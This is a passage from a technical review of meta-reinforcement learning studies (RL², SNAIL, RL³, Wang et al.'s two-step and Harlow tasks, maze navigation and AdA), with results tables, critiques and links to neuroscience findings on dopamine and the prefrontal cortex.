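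### Distance from the optimum

No Bayes-optimal score was available for comparison, because calculating one exactly would mean considering every possible combination of 500 transition counts and 50 reward totals, which is infeasible. Mishra and colleagues, who repeated the experiment with their SNAIL model, used a standard that is easier to compute. They ran dynamic programming on the true rewards and transitions of each task and divided every method's score by the result. A player who has to learn the task cannot match this optimum on average.

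| Episodes | Epsilon-greedy | OPSRL | RL² | SNAIL | SNAIL without attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.640 | 0.694 | 0.752 | 0.766 | 0.616 |
| 25 | 0.727 | 0.819 | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.684 |
| 50 | 0.793 | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.908 | 0.699 |
| 75 | 0.831 | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.930 | 0.726 |
| 100 | 0.857 | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.728 |

Random play scores 0.48 on this scale. RL² rises from 0.752 at 10 episodes to 0.922 at 100, but OPSRL scores higher at 100 episodes, with 0.951.

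The standard seems slightly too low. The scores imply an optimum of 20.8 per episode, but the player described above, who knows the rewards and doesn't plan, would average 21.6. With 1,000 tasks, chance cannot explain the difference. Discounting rewards by 0.99 per step would lower the optimum by about this much, although Mishra and colleagues do not mention doing so. Measured against 21.6, RL² reaches 0.72 at 10 episodes and 0.88 at 100, and the ranking of the methods stays the same.

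Part of the shortfall at 10 episodes is unavoidable. A player earns 1 on average on the first visit to a state and at most 1.28 on the second, while one who knew the rewards would earn 2.16 both times. Across ten states, this difference lowers the highest attainable total for 10 episodes by about 20 points, from about 218 to just under 200. RL² earned 156.2. The Bayes-optimal score must be lower than 200, because the player still loses reward while learning after the second visit, but how much lower is unclear.

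### Looking up earlier visits to a state

SNAIL beats RL² at every length, though only barely at 25 episodes. Its advantage is largest at 100 episodes, where it closes about two thirds of the gap between RL² and OPSRL. SNAIL and RL² again used the same outer algorithm, so the improvement comes from the network.

Attention made no difference on bandits, but without it here, SNAIL scores below epsilon-greedy play at every length and improves little after 25 episodes. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to a limited capacity for storing past experience. The comparison with ten separate bandits suggests a more specific problem, which is that the network can't reliably find the results of earlier visits to the current state. It needs these results to choose well, but they may be anywhere in the history, and convolutions can't search for them by content as attention can. A player who ignored the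 state and always took the action with the best overall average would score about 0.67, not far below the 0.728 that SNAIL without attention reaches at 100 episodes.

Attention alone was no better than random play, as on bandits. Mishra and colleagues also tested MAML, which trains a network's starting weights so that a single ordinary gradient step adapts it to a new task. It scored only 0.563 at 10 episodes and 0.591 at 25, and they could not train it successfully on longer trials. General-purpose gradient learning apparently makes poor use of so little data, whereas RL² can learn an update suited to these tasks.

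### Adding value estimates to the input

Bhatia, Nashed and Zilberstein tried to improve performance on long trials by giving the network the results of part of the calculation that the hand-designed algorithms perform. In their method, RL³, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm runs alongside the network in each task. After every step, it updates a table of estimated rewards and transitions, then computes $Q$ values by dynamic programming, using the formula given above. The network receives the $Q$ values for the current state as extra inputs, along with the number of times it has tried each action there. The table is kept between episodes and reset for each new task. Outer training is otherwise the same as in RL².

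The estimates compress a history of any length into a few numbers, and with enough data they indicate the best policy for any task, even one unlike those in training. Early estimates can be misleading. For example, Bhatia and colleagues assume a reward of 0 for untried actions, although the true average in these tasks is 1. The network can learn from the counts how much weight to give each estimate, and it still receives the full history.

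For a fair comparison, they strengthened RL² by replacing its recurrent network with a transformer and adding step counters to its inputs. Besides bandits and the random decision processes, they used grid worlds of 11 × 11 and 13 × 13 tiles, in which the agent must find a goal among obstacles, slippery tiles and deadly tiles. They trained three networks per method and reported the median network's results.

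| Task | Steps | RL² | RL³ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random processes | 100 | 159.5 | 158.9 | −0.6 |
| Random processes | 500 | 927.8 | 926.9 | −0.9 |
| Random processes, altered rewards | 500 | 772.8 | 775.9 | +3.1 |
| Random processes, trained on 500 steps | 1,000 | 1871.8 | 1916.8 | +45.0 |
| Grid, 11 × 11 | 250 | 524.3 | 630.8 | +106.5 |
| Grid, 13 × 13 | 350 | 583.6 | 901.9 | +318.3 |

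The value estimates do not help on random decision processes of the same length as in training, even though they give the network almost exactly the record it needs for the current state. Presumably the transformer can already extract that record from a history of up to 500 steps. The two methods also differ by only about 1 per cent on five-armed bandits.

The result changes when a trial lasts 1,000 steps, twice as long as those in training. The transformer then receives only a moving window of recent steps, while the value estimates still cover the whole trial. RL² earns 1871.8, only 16.2 more than it would in two separate trials of 500 steps, so it hardly benefits from the longer trial. RL³ earns 1916.8, which is 63 more than in two separate trials. This is about the same as the 1913.7 of the 2016 network, which had trained on 1,000 steps, but below OPSRL's 1973.9.

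The large gains on grids are consistent with transitions mattering little in the random processes. In a grid, the agent can reach a distant goal only through a sequence of moves, so values computed by planning contain information that a record of immediate rewards lacks. RL³ kept most of its advantage when Bhatia and colleagues merged neighbouring tiles in pairs for the value calculation. This version scored 831.3 on the 13 × 13 grids. It took about 10 per cent more computing time per trial than RL², while full RL³ took about twice as long.

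According to the abstract of the published paper, RL³ also generalises better to tasks outside the training distribution. The evidence for this is weak for the random processes. Bhatia and colleagues replaced the normally distributed rewards with fixed ones drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and RL³ then led by 3.1, a small margin given standard errors of 1.7 for each method. An appendix describes a change to the transitions instead, but the scores are consistent with the uniform rewards, under which a player who knew the rewards would earn about 833.

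On the 13 × 13 grids, RL³ was ahead in all five altered versions, but it had already led by 318 on the original ones. The lead was almost unchanged with more obstacles (307) or more slippery tiles (313). It was 364 with more deadly tiles, a change within the margin of error, and fell to 189 when the goal was always in a corner. The lead clearly grew only when ordinary moves became fully predictable, reaching 614. Bhatia and colleagues point out that value estimates become accurate faster in such grids. In most of these tests, then, RL³ kept an advantage it already had on familiar tasks.

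## Wang et al.: two tasks borrowed from psychology and neuroscience

In Duan and colleagues' random decision processes, a network could get almost the full reward while ignoring where its actions led. Wang and colleagues tried a much smaller task, in which a network that ignores where its actions lead gets less reward. They based it on the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to find out whether people and animals plan ahead. They also adapted a 1949 study of monkeys to test learning from a single result. Both tasks later became part of a theory of how the brain learns from reward.

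### The two-step task

The task has three states. Every episode starts in $S_1$, where the agent chooses between two actions. Action $a_1$ leads to $S_2$ with probability 0.75 and to $S_3$ with probability 0.25, and action $a_2$ has the opposite probabilities. Either $S_2$ or $S_3$ gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and the other does so with probability 0.1. The more rewarding state varies at random between trials but stays fixed for the ten episodes of a trial. The transition probabilities are the same in every trial.

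The better first action has an expected value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, and the other has an expected value of 0.30. At one point the paper gives these values as 0.9 and 0.1, which are the payouts of the second states.

Model-free control relies on how much reward each action has brought, without using knowledge of where actions lead. In its simplest form, it uses the Rescorla-Wagner rule to move the value of the chosen first action towards the payout at the end of the episode, with learning rate $\alpha$.

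If both values start at 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a reward raises the chosen action's value to 0.75 and a payout of 0 lowers it to 0.25. The other action's value stays at 0.5. The learner therefore tends to repeat its choice after a reward and switch after a payout of 0, no matter which state it passed through.

Model-based control uses the transition probabilities to work out what each action is worth. Suppose the agent receives a reward in $S_2$ in the first episode. This is nine times as likely if $S_2$ is the richer state, so the probability that it is richer rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected payout is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in $S_2$ and 0.18 in $S_3$, which gives

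$$Q(a_1)=0.75\times0.82+0.25\times0.18=0.66,\qquad Q(a_2)=0.34.$$

The best next choice is $a_1$, whichever action led to $S_2$ the first time. An agent that chose $a_1$ should repeat it. An agent that chose $a_2$ and got to $S_2$ by a rare transition should switch, even though $a_2$ has just earned a reward. (The paper offers $a_2$ leading to $S_3$ as an example of a rare transition, but by its own probabilities that is the common one.)

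The two kinds of control make the following predictions for an agent that has just chosen $a_1$.

| State reached | Payout | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_2$ (common) | 1 | repeat | repeat |
| $S_3$ (rare) | 1 | repeat | switch |
| $S_2$ (common) | 0 | switch | switch |
| $S_3$ (rare) | 0 | switch | repeat |

In the second episode, the model-based agent earns 0.66 on average, the model-free agent 0.58 and random play 0.50. The model-based agent's advantage over the model-free one is larger than in the original task, where common transitions have a probability of 0.7, each second-stage state offers another choice, and the payout rates drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. Kool, Cushman and Gershman found in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) that planning does not increase reward in that version. Wang and colleagues cite this work as their reason for changing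 the design.

The network was the same as for the bandits, except that it also received the current state. With its weights frozen, it repeated and switched choices in the pattern shown in the model-based column. Without the reward as an input, it performed at chance level. Wang and colleagues call the effect surprising because the outer algorithm, advantage actor-critic, is model-free, but they add that other interpretations are possible.

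### A model-free learner that looks like a planner

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had already published the main objection. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, they simulated several learners on a simplified two-step task and found two ways that model-free learning can look like planning.

One is a statistical artefact. With Wang and colleagues' probabilities, the better first action leads to a rewarded common transition 67.5 per cent of the time, and the worse action only 7.5 per cent. For a rewarded rare transition, the figures are 2.5 and 22.5 per cent respectively. A model-free learner usually picks the better action when it already values that action much more highly than the other. Rewarded common transitions therefore tend to occur when the learner's preference is strong and it would probably have repeated its choice anyway. This makes it look sensitive to transitions even though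 it doesn't use them in its calculations. A purely model-free learner would still respond to reward regardless of the transition, so the artefact cannot easily explain the network's purely model-based pattern.

The other possibility is harder to dismiss, because a model-free learner can treat the last result as a cue for the next choice. It then learns separate action values for four situations: a reward in $S_2$, a reward in $S_3$, no reward in $S_2$ and no reward in $S_3$. Over many trials it learns that $a_1$ yields more reward after a reward in $S_2$ or no reward in $S_3$, and that $a_2$ does in the other two situations. These choices match the model-based ones in the table, but the learner makes them without looking ahead.

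A more capable version keeps a running estimate of which second state is more likely to give a reward and has a fixed habit for each case. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, this learner earned as much reward as a planner, and its choices looked very similar. Fitting both models to the choices could distinguish them, but the simulated data sets were far larger than those from typical experiments.

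Wang and colleagues' version of the task suits this strategy well. The payout rates of the two second states add up to 1, so the running count from the linked bandits is enough to track the richer one. Since $a_1$ is always the better route to $S_2$, outer training can build that connection into the weights, and the agent never has to calculate with the transition probabilities during a trial. By the formula for the linked bandits, this rule makes about 0.8 wrong choices per trial and earns 6.7 of the 7.0 an agent would earn by knowing the richer state from the start.

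Wang and colleagues suspect in their conclusion that their network may work this way. They expect the method to produce procedures that are neither clearly model-free nor clearly model-based when tasks vary widely but share some structure.

The experiment does support the narrower claim that the learned procedure differs from basic model-free learning. A model-free algorithm produced a network whose choices take account of the task's transitions, although nobody gave the network the transition probabilities. The simple update above would have favoured repeating an action after any reward, so the network cannot be using that update. However, the experiment does not show that the network plans by looking ahead.

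Akam and colleagues suggest a better test: reversing the transition probabilities from time to time. A reward in $S_2$ would then favour $a_1$ in some periods and $a_2$ in others, so a fixed habit would fail, while a planner could update its model. Simulations in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) included such reversals but signalled them with a cue. This makes the test easier to pass without planning, because an agent can learn one set of habits for each cue.

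### The follow-up with 100 episodes per trial

In their 2018 paper, Wang and colleagues returned to the two-step task with a design used for rats. Common transitions now had a probability of 0.8, trials lasted 100 episodes, and the payout rates had a 2.5 per cent chance of switching before each episode. All eight networks showed the model-based pattern.

They also examined how results from up to five episodes back influenced each choice, and concluded that the pattern rules out an alternative model-free mechanism. It does rule out a learner that uses only the last result as a cue, since older results don't affect that learner's choices, but it doesn't rule out the learner that tracks the richer state. In Akam and colleagues' simulations, the influence of past results faded gradually for that learner too, as it did for the planner.

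Another comparison used the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an agent gets or now expects and what it expected before. The errors of one trained network closely matched those of a model-based algorithm ($r^2=0.89$) and showed no relation to the part of the model-free errors that was independent of the model-based ones. But this model-based algorithm estimated which second state was more rewarding, and a network with the same estimate and a fixed habit could produce much the same errors.

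Training also favoured habits. Akam and colleagues expect habitual strategies mainly after long practice, because it takes many reversals to reveal how the place of a reward relates to the best next action. Human participants typically play about 200 episodes and know the task's structure beforehand, whereas the 2018 networks trained on a million episodes.

### Harlow's monkeys and the screen version

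In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow showed monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one covering a well with food and the other covering an empty well. The monkey chose one, and then the objects reappeared, randomly placed on the left and right. The food stayed under the same object for six presentations, and then Harlow introduced a new pair. At first the monkeys took several presentations to settle on the right object. After a few hundred pairs, they chose correctly from the second presentation on. Harlow called this learning to learn.

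Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. Each presentation is one episode, and a trial has up to ten.

1. A small cross appears in the middle of the screen. The agent turns its view left or right until the cross is in the centre, and gets a reward of 0.2 for holding it there for four steps.
2. Two photographs appear, one on each side. The agent selects one by turning towards it.
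3. The rewarded photograph pays 1 and the other −1. Both disappear, and after ten steps the cross returns.

The same two photographs appear throughout a trial, on randomly assigned sides, and the same one always gives a reward of 1. Each trial uses a new pair from a set of 1,000. Wang and colleagues tested the network on another 1,000 that were not used in training.

An agent can only guess on the first choice, which earns 0 on average. If that choice pays 1, the agent should keep choosing the same photograph, and if it pays −1, it should switch to the other. Each of the remaining nine choices can then earn 1, so the most an agent can expect from ten choices is 9, not counting the rewards for the cross.

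The successful networks learned this strategy. From the second episode on, they always chose the rewarded photograph, whether or not their first choice had been right. Wang and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starting points with the best settings they had found. Of those with two stacked LSTMs, only 43 per cent reached the highest possible performance, compared with 26 per cent of those with a single LSTM. In the 2018 paper, where trials had six episodes as in Harlow's study, 14 of 50 single-LSTM networks (28 per cent) succeeded.

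Part of the difficulty is unrelated to Harlow's problem. The agent sees only an 84 × 84 pixel image and can turn in a full circle, while the screen takes up just 65 degrees of its surroundings. It has to learn to stay facing the screen, find the cross and select a photograph before it can learn which photograph is rewarded. Wang and colleagues report that performance was zero for much of the early training for this reason.

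### What the network learns from a single result

A successful network learns the rules of the game during training, including that one of the two photographs is rewarded throughout a trial, that its side doesn't matter, and that a −1 for one photograph means a 1 for the other. The 2016 training runs lasted about 100,000 trials in each of 32 parallel copies of the task, or more than three million in all. Within a trial, the network then only has to learn which photograph is rewarded, and one result is enough for that.

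The experiment still goes beyond the bandit in which one arm reveals which other arm is best. A single pull was also enough to find the answer in that task, but the network had seen all ten possible answers in training. In this experiment, it must choose between photographs it has never seen. It must keep enough information about them in its hidden state to recognise the right one 20 to 30 steps later, possibly on the other side of the screen, so neither remembering particular training photographs nor preferring one side would help.

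A network might also solve the task by a partial strategy, such as remembering only the unrewarded photograph and avoiding it. The 2018 paper describes a version meant to rule out simpler strategies, in which the rewarded photograph stayed the same but a new unrewarded one appeared in every episode. The networks trained on it did just as well. However, from the second episode on, the rewarded photograph is always the familiar one, so an agent could choose correctly without remembering any reward.

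Wang and colleagues mention a variant in 2016 that closes this gap. Again only one photograph stays the same, but it is the good one in some trials and the bad one in others. Familiarity alone no longer identifies the good photograph, so the agent has to combine it with the result of its first choice. They report that the same kind of network could also solve this version, but give no success rates.

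### A theory of dopamine and the prefrontal cortex

Wang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the brain learns in a similar way. In the standard theory, the chemical messenger dopamine signals reward prediction errors. These errors strengthen or weaken synapses, the connections between nerve cells, so that rewarded actions become more likely.

Two sets of findings fit this account poorly. Cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keep track of recent actions, rewards and values, as if this region had a learning procedure of its own. Dopamine signals also reflect knowledge of a task's structure that simple model-free learning would not provide.

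The new theory treats the prefrontal cortex and the deeper regions connected to it as a recurrent network. Dopamine slowly adjusts the network's synapses over many related tasks, which corresponds to outer training. Fast learning within a task takes place in the cells' activity, which corresponds to the hidden state. The network also produces the values that dopamine signals depend on, so those values reflect whatever it has inferred about the task.

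Wang and colleagues supported the theory with six simulations, all with frozen weights during testing. Besides the two-step task, Harlow's task and the bandit with changing volatility, they reproduced three findings from animal experiments:

- **Choice history.** Monkeys chose between two targets whose chance of reward kept changing, and divided their choices roughly in proportion to the rewards from each. The network did the same. Its units carried information about the last action, the last reward and the current values, as cells in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex do.
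- **Inferred value.** Only one of two targets gave monkeys juice, and the roles sometimes reversed. After a monkey had experienced the change at one target, its dopamine response to the other changed too. The network's prediction errors followed the same pattern.
- **Artificial dopamine signals.** Rats chose between a small certain reward and a large uncertain one. Blocking dopamine when a lever paid out made the rats choose it less, and triggering dopamine when the risky lever failed to pay made them choose it more. Wang and colleagues gave a network the prediction error as an input instead of the reward. Altering this input shifted its choices in the same directions, although no weights changed.

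The last simulation suggests a new interpretation of the rat experiment, that dopamine affected behaviour by carrying information about reward rather than by changing synapses. But Wang et al. designed the simulations to reproduce general patterns, not to fit the data closely. The simulations show that one simple design can account for many findings, but they don't show that the brain uses it. More direct evidence would require experiments that interfere with synaptic change and brain activity separately.

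### Tests in animals

Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues did this in mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (2023). The animals chose between two water spouts, and the better spout changed every 60 to 80 choices. Over several weeks of daily sessions, they learned to base their choices more closely on recent rewards.

When the researchers blocked a common form of synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, the mice improved more slowly. The same treatment had no detectable effect on mice that had already mastered the task. But silencing the region's activity in expert mice largely removed the influence of past rewards on their next choice. Slow learning thus depended on synaptic change in this region and fast learning on its activity, as the theory predicts.

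The evidence is limited by small groups, with five mice in each of the synapse experiments. Other forms of synaptic change may still contribute to fast learning, and the experiment did not test whether dopamine trains this region. The mice also practised one task with reversals, whereas Harlow's monkeys repeatedly met new objects. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (2022) comes closer to Harlow's design. Its mice worked through a series of problems with the same structure and made fewer mistakes in the order of their actions from one problem to the next.

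In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded how prefrontal activity changed as four rats learned a rule. The rats collected rewards in a maze with three areas, and the rule was that rewards in an area became scarcer while a rat stayed there and recovered once it left. Early on, value-related activity moved in opposite directions after a reward and after no reward. Later it moved towards leaving in both cases, consistent with the rule. This fits the idea that experience reshapes the fast learning procedure, but the study did not examine the synapses.

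Dopamine's role in fast learning is more doubtful. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained 18 mice on a two-step task in which the better of two reward ports changed periodically. The animals' choices alone could not show whether they planned or inferred which port was currently better, but dopamine recordings could. A reward at one port lowered the dopamine response to the other port in the next episode, as expected if the mice inferred a single hidden state that governs both. Such inference resembles the strategy that Wang and colleagues suspected their network used.

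Rewards strongly affected the mice's next choices, but activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons at the time of the result did not. This is consistent with the idea that fast learning doesn't depend on dopamine changing synapses. At least for this task, it counts against the version of the theory in which dopamine also carries information about recent rewards to the prefrontal network. Wang and colleagues had allowed for other sources of that information, such as the taste of juice.

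Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their results with a different model, in which the cortex learns to predict what the animal will observe next. In this model, dopamine trains only the basal ganglia, a group of deeper brain regions that learn values and actions, whereas in Wang and colleagues' theory it also trains the prefrontal network. The mice were already highly trained, so the experiment cannot show which signal had trained their cortex to track the better port. Disrupting dopamine from the start of training, while recording from the cortex, could help to decide between the models. If the cortex still learned to track the better port, it would be more likely to have learned through prediction than through dopamine.

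## Finding a goal again in a maze

The maze experiments have the richest inputs and the longest trials in either paper. The agent sees only an image of the view ahead, and once it has reached the goal, it should get back there faster. As in Harlow's task, the agent can learn what it needs from a single success, but in a maze it first has to explore to find the goal, and then remember the place or the way there for dozens of steps.

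### A new maze in every trial

Duan and colleagues built their mazes in ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*. The agent receives a 30 × 40 pixel colour image and can turn 5 degrees left, turn 5 degrees right or move 10 centimetres forward. The reward is +1 for reaching the goal, −0.04 for each step and −0.001 for hitting a wall. The step penalty strongly favours speed. Reaching the goal in 25 steps gives a total reward of 0, and failing to reach it in 250 steps gives −10.

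Each training trial used one of 1,000 random combinations of maze layout and goal position. The mazes measured 5 × 5 cells, and the agent had two episodes of up to 250 steps each, with the layout and goal unchanged. The best plan is therefore to search efficiently in the first episode and walk straight to the goal in the second. Duan and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 new combinations. They also tested it in 9 × 9 mazes, with up to 1,000 steps per episode, and in trials of five episodes, neither of which had been used in training.

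For outer training in the maze, Duan and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 0.99, from 0.3 in the bandit experiments, and left the discount factor unchanged. A surprise 50 steps after an action still has a weight of about 0.37, so a useful turn in the first episode can get direct credit for a quick finish in the second.

The results were as follows. The last column adds the failed runs to the average for large mazes, at their full 1,000 steps.

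| Episode | Steps, small | Success, small | Steps, large | Success, large | Steps, large, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% | 204 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% | 180 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% | 204 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% | 199 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% | 202 |

From the first episode to the second, the average path became 25 per cent shorter in small mazes and 16 per cent shorter in large ones. The test mazes were new, so the network cannot have stored their goals in its weights during training.

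The network shows most of its skill in the first episode. Mishra and colleagues, who later repeated the experiment, report that random play takes about 188 steps in the small mazes. The trained network needs 52 on its first visit, and what it learns there cuts another 13 steps from the next visit. In outer training, the network thus mainly learned how to move and search. But searching also depends on the hidden state, because the agent has to remember which corridors it has tried.

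### What the averages leave out

The published path lengths cover only successful runs. This makes little difference in small mazes, where failures are rare. In large mazes, including the failures leaves a gain of 24 steps in the second episode and almost none from the third episode on.

The paths lengthen again in the third episode in both sizes of maze. Duan and colleagues describe this as reasonable extrapolation, and in small mazes the agent keeps about two thirds of its gain. It probably loses the rest because training trials ended after two episodes. Outer training never rewarded the network for remembering the goal after reaching it a second time, and the network had never carried its hidden state into a third episode.

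Duan and colleagues also report that the agent improved in 91.7 per cent of small mazes and 71.4 per cent of large ones. This measure counts every maze in which the second path was as short as the first or shorter, so an agent that repeated its first route every time would score 100 per cent. Networks without memory of the first episode also score fairly high, as the control runs in the next section show.

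In about 8 per cent of small mazes and 29 per cent of large ones, the agent's second path was longer than its first. Mishra and colleagues state that the start and the goal both stay the same within a trial, so an agent that remembered its first route would never need more steps the second time. Duan and colleagues illustrate one failure, in which the agent reaches the goal and then explores in the second episode as if it had never been there. In *RL^2*, a web page with videos of the agent, Duan, Schulman and colleagues call such behaviour "very occasional" and describe another run in which the agent glimpses the goal without reacting and wanders back and forth. "Very occasional" may be fair for small mazes but seems to understate the problem in large ones.

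All these figures come from the best of several training runs. Performance varied greatly with the random starting weights, so a typical run would do worse.

### Four alcoves in a fixed maze

Wang and colleagues reinterpreted an existing maze experiment instead of running a new one. It came from *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* by Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), another DeepMind paper from the same month, which does not mention meta-learning. Hubert Soyer and Dharshan Kumaran worked on both papers.

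The maze is shaped like the letter I, with a central corridor and two arms at each end. The goal is in an alcove in one of the four arms, hidden from the corridor. The layout never changes. The goal stays in the same alcove for a whole trial and moves at random between trials. Each time the agent reaches the goal, it earns 10 points and reappears in the corridor, until the time runs out. Each run from the corridor to the goal is an episode.

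Wang and colleagues report that a trained network with memory took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time in a trial and about 30 steps on later visits. A network without memory did not get faster. They conclude that the network with memory had learned a procedure for finding the goal again after a single success.

Mirowski and colleagues measured these times in seconds, at about ten steps per second, in several mazes. The table compares three of their networks. One has no memory, and one is an LSTM that receives only images. The third has two stacked LSTMs, which also receive the last action, the last reward and the agent's velocity. It was also trained to predict the distance to the surfaces in view. Each pair of numbers gives the time to the first visit and the average for later visits.

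| Maze | No memory | LSTM, images only | Stacked LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze, goal in one of four alcoves | 9.3 → 9.0 | 15.3 → 3.2 | 8.8 → 2.5 |
| 5 × 10, goal always in the same place | 8.8 → 8.7 | 6.1 → 5.9 | 5.9 → 5.4 |
| 5 × 10, goal moves between trials | 11.0 → 9.9 | 11.1 → 9.2 | 14.0 → 7.1 |
| 9 × 15, goal moves between trials | 27.3 → 28.2 | 21.5 → 29.7 | 15.4 → 15.0 |

When the goal is always in the same place, the networks can store the route in their weights, so they have nothing to discover within a trial and none gets much faster. The large drop in the I-maze therefore comes from learning where the goal is, not simply from the agent orienting itself.

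The LSTM that receives only images allows a cleaner comparison with the memoryless network than the one Wang and colleagues chose. Their network also differs from the memoryless one in its inputs, and the published times for stacked LSTMs all come from versions with additional training goals. The simple LSTM has the same inputs as the memoryless network and still becomes almost five times as fast, so memory is enough to produce the effect. The network also does not need the reward as an input here, whereas the bandit networks performed at chance level without it. In the I-maze, the agent can see the goal object when it gets there, so the image already shows that it has found the goal.

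Mirowski and colleagues found that none of the networks they tested in the 9 × 15 maze reached the goal faster after the first visit, and they attribute this to the maze's size and difficulty. Wang and colleagues discuss only the I-maze, where the time to reach the goal dropped the most.

### How much the agent has to learn

In the I-maze, the agent only has to find out during a trial which of the four alcoves holds the goal. The network can store everything else in its weights, including the layout and the way to each alcove. In the mazes of Duan and colleagues, the layout is also new in each trial, so the agent must discover which passages exist while it looks for the goal. Mirowski and colleagues doubted that their stacked LSTMs had enough memory for randomly generated mazes, but Duan and colleagues showed that a recurrent network could handle such mazes to some extent, at least when they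 were small.

The I-maze is harder in one respect, because its agent reappears at a random position facing a random direction and must recognise where it is before it can choose a route. In the other design, both episodes begin at the same place, so the agent could repeat the useful part of its first route without knowing the maze's overall layout.

Even in the I-maze, the network need not represent the goal as a place. Mirowski and colleagues compared the activity of the LSTM units for the four goal positions. The simple LSTM's activity formed four clusters, one for each goal. In a stacked network, the activity of the LSTM that chose the actions formed only two main clusters, each shared by diagonally opposite arms. The same turns lead to both of these arms, depending on which way the agent is facing. This LSTM seems to have held something closer to a set of directions, and the other LSTM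 probably supplied the information about the current goal.

Neither study compared its agents with an optimal or hand-designed explorer. Mishra and colleagues point out that no optimal algorithm is known for the randomly generated mazes, but partial comparisons were possible. The length of the shortest route is easy to compute from the layout, and would have shown how many of the 39.1 steps in the second episode were unavoidable. For the first episode, a simple rule such as following one wall would have been a useful baseline. Mirowski and colleagues suggest a comparison with SLAM, a family of robotics methods that build a map while tracking the robot's position on it.

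Without such a standard, the claim by Duan and colleagues that RL² scales up to high-dimensional problems means only that the method can work with images and sparse rewards. It doesn't establish near-optimal play, which their bandit results came close to in short trials. Wang and colleagues do call the behaviour in the I-maze "near-optimal", and a rough calculation gives this some support. An agent that never enters the same alcove twice should need at most about four times as long for its first visit as for later ones, and the stacked LSTMs in the table needed 3.5 times as long. But this ratio doesn't measure how directly the agent walks. Mirowski and colleagues give no human comparison for the I-maze, but they had a professional game player set a standard in the other four mazes. Their best agents matched the player when the goal was fixed. When it moved between trials, the agents reached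 about 91 per cent of the player's score in the smaller maze and 59 per cent in the larger one.

### The same mazes with SNAIL

Mishra and colleagues tested their SNAIL model on the randomly generated mazes because they considered that design the harder of the two. As with the bandits, the comparison is mainly between networks. The table gives the average number of steps in each episode.

| | Small, episode 1 | Small, episode 2 | Large, episode 1 | Large, episode 2 |
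|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 188.6 | 187.7 | 420.2 | 420.8 |
| Recurrent network | 52.4 | 39.1 | 180.1 | 150.6 |
| SNAIL | 50.3 | 34.8 | 140.5 | 105.9 |

The recurrent network's figures match those of Duan and colleagues except for a small difference in the last column, so they are very probably the earlier results reused. If SNAIL's averages include failed runs, as the description "average episode length" suggests, its lead is slightly larger than it appears. Mishra and colleagues also give the penalty per step as 0.01 instead of 0.04. This should matter little, since almost every run reaches the goal and either penalty favours shorter paths.

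In small mazes, SNAIL is barely faster than the recurrent network in the first episode but more than four steps faster in the second. This fits Mishra and colleagues' observation that the recurrent network had more trouble remembering where the goal was. In large mazes, SNAIL is 40 steps faster in the first episode. Better access to earlier images probably helps it avoid corridors it has already searched, which matters more in a larger maze.

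Duan and colleagues had expected better outer algorithms to fix the forgetting. SNAIL shows that a different network can also reduce it. SNAIL still took an average of 34.8 steps on its second attempt at a small maze, and we can't tell how much it could have improved without knowing the shortest routes.

### From mazes to large 3D worlds

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trace a line of research from RL² to DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA. The Adaptive Agents Team (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, describe this system as an application of the 2016 method on a much larger scale. (The team uses the words "trial" and "episode" the other way round from Duan and colleagues.)

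Its tasks take place in XLand 2.0, a program that generates 3D worlds with objects, goals and rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The program can hide all or part of a rule, so the agent has to experiment to find out how to make the object it needs. A wrong combination may use up an object and make the goal unreachable until the next episode. AdA therefore often has to work out how its world behaves, whereas the 2016 agents had to find a place.

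AdA's training pool contained 25 billion tasks, while Duan and colleagues used 1,000 mazes. An automatic curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that stage, which greatly improved the results. A smaller agent, trained beforehand, also guided AdA early in its training.

On more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new tasks from the same source, AdA's score in the last episode rose with the number of episodes. It continued to improve when trials had 8 or 13 episodes, although training trials had at most 6. The network in the 2016 mazes, however, got slower as soon as a trial exceeded the length used in training. AdA may have kept improving because its training trials ranged from 1 to 6 episodes, so it could not rely on a fixed end. It also received information about the current episode and the time.

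The Adaptive Agents Team compared AdA with two standards that the 2016 studies lacked. One was a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks to approximate unlimited practice. In a task with hidden rules, AdA came close to that version's score after eight episodes. The other was human performance on 30 tasks the team designed by hand. AdA improved over successive episodes about as quickly as the human players, and at least as quickly on most tasks. The scores are harder to compare because the players reported delays in the controls. People also solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that rarely occurs in XLand.

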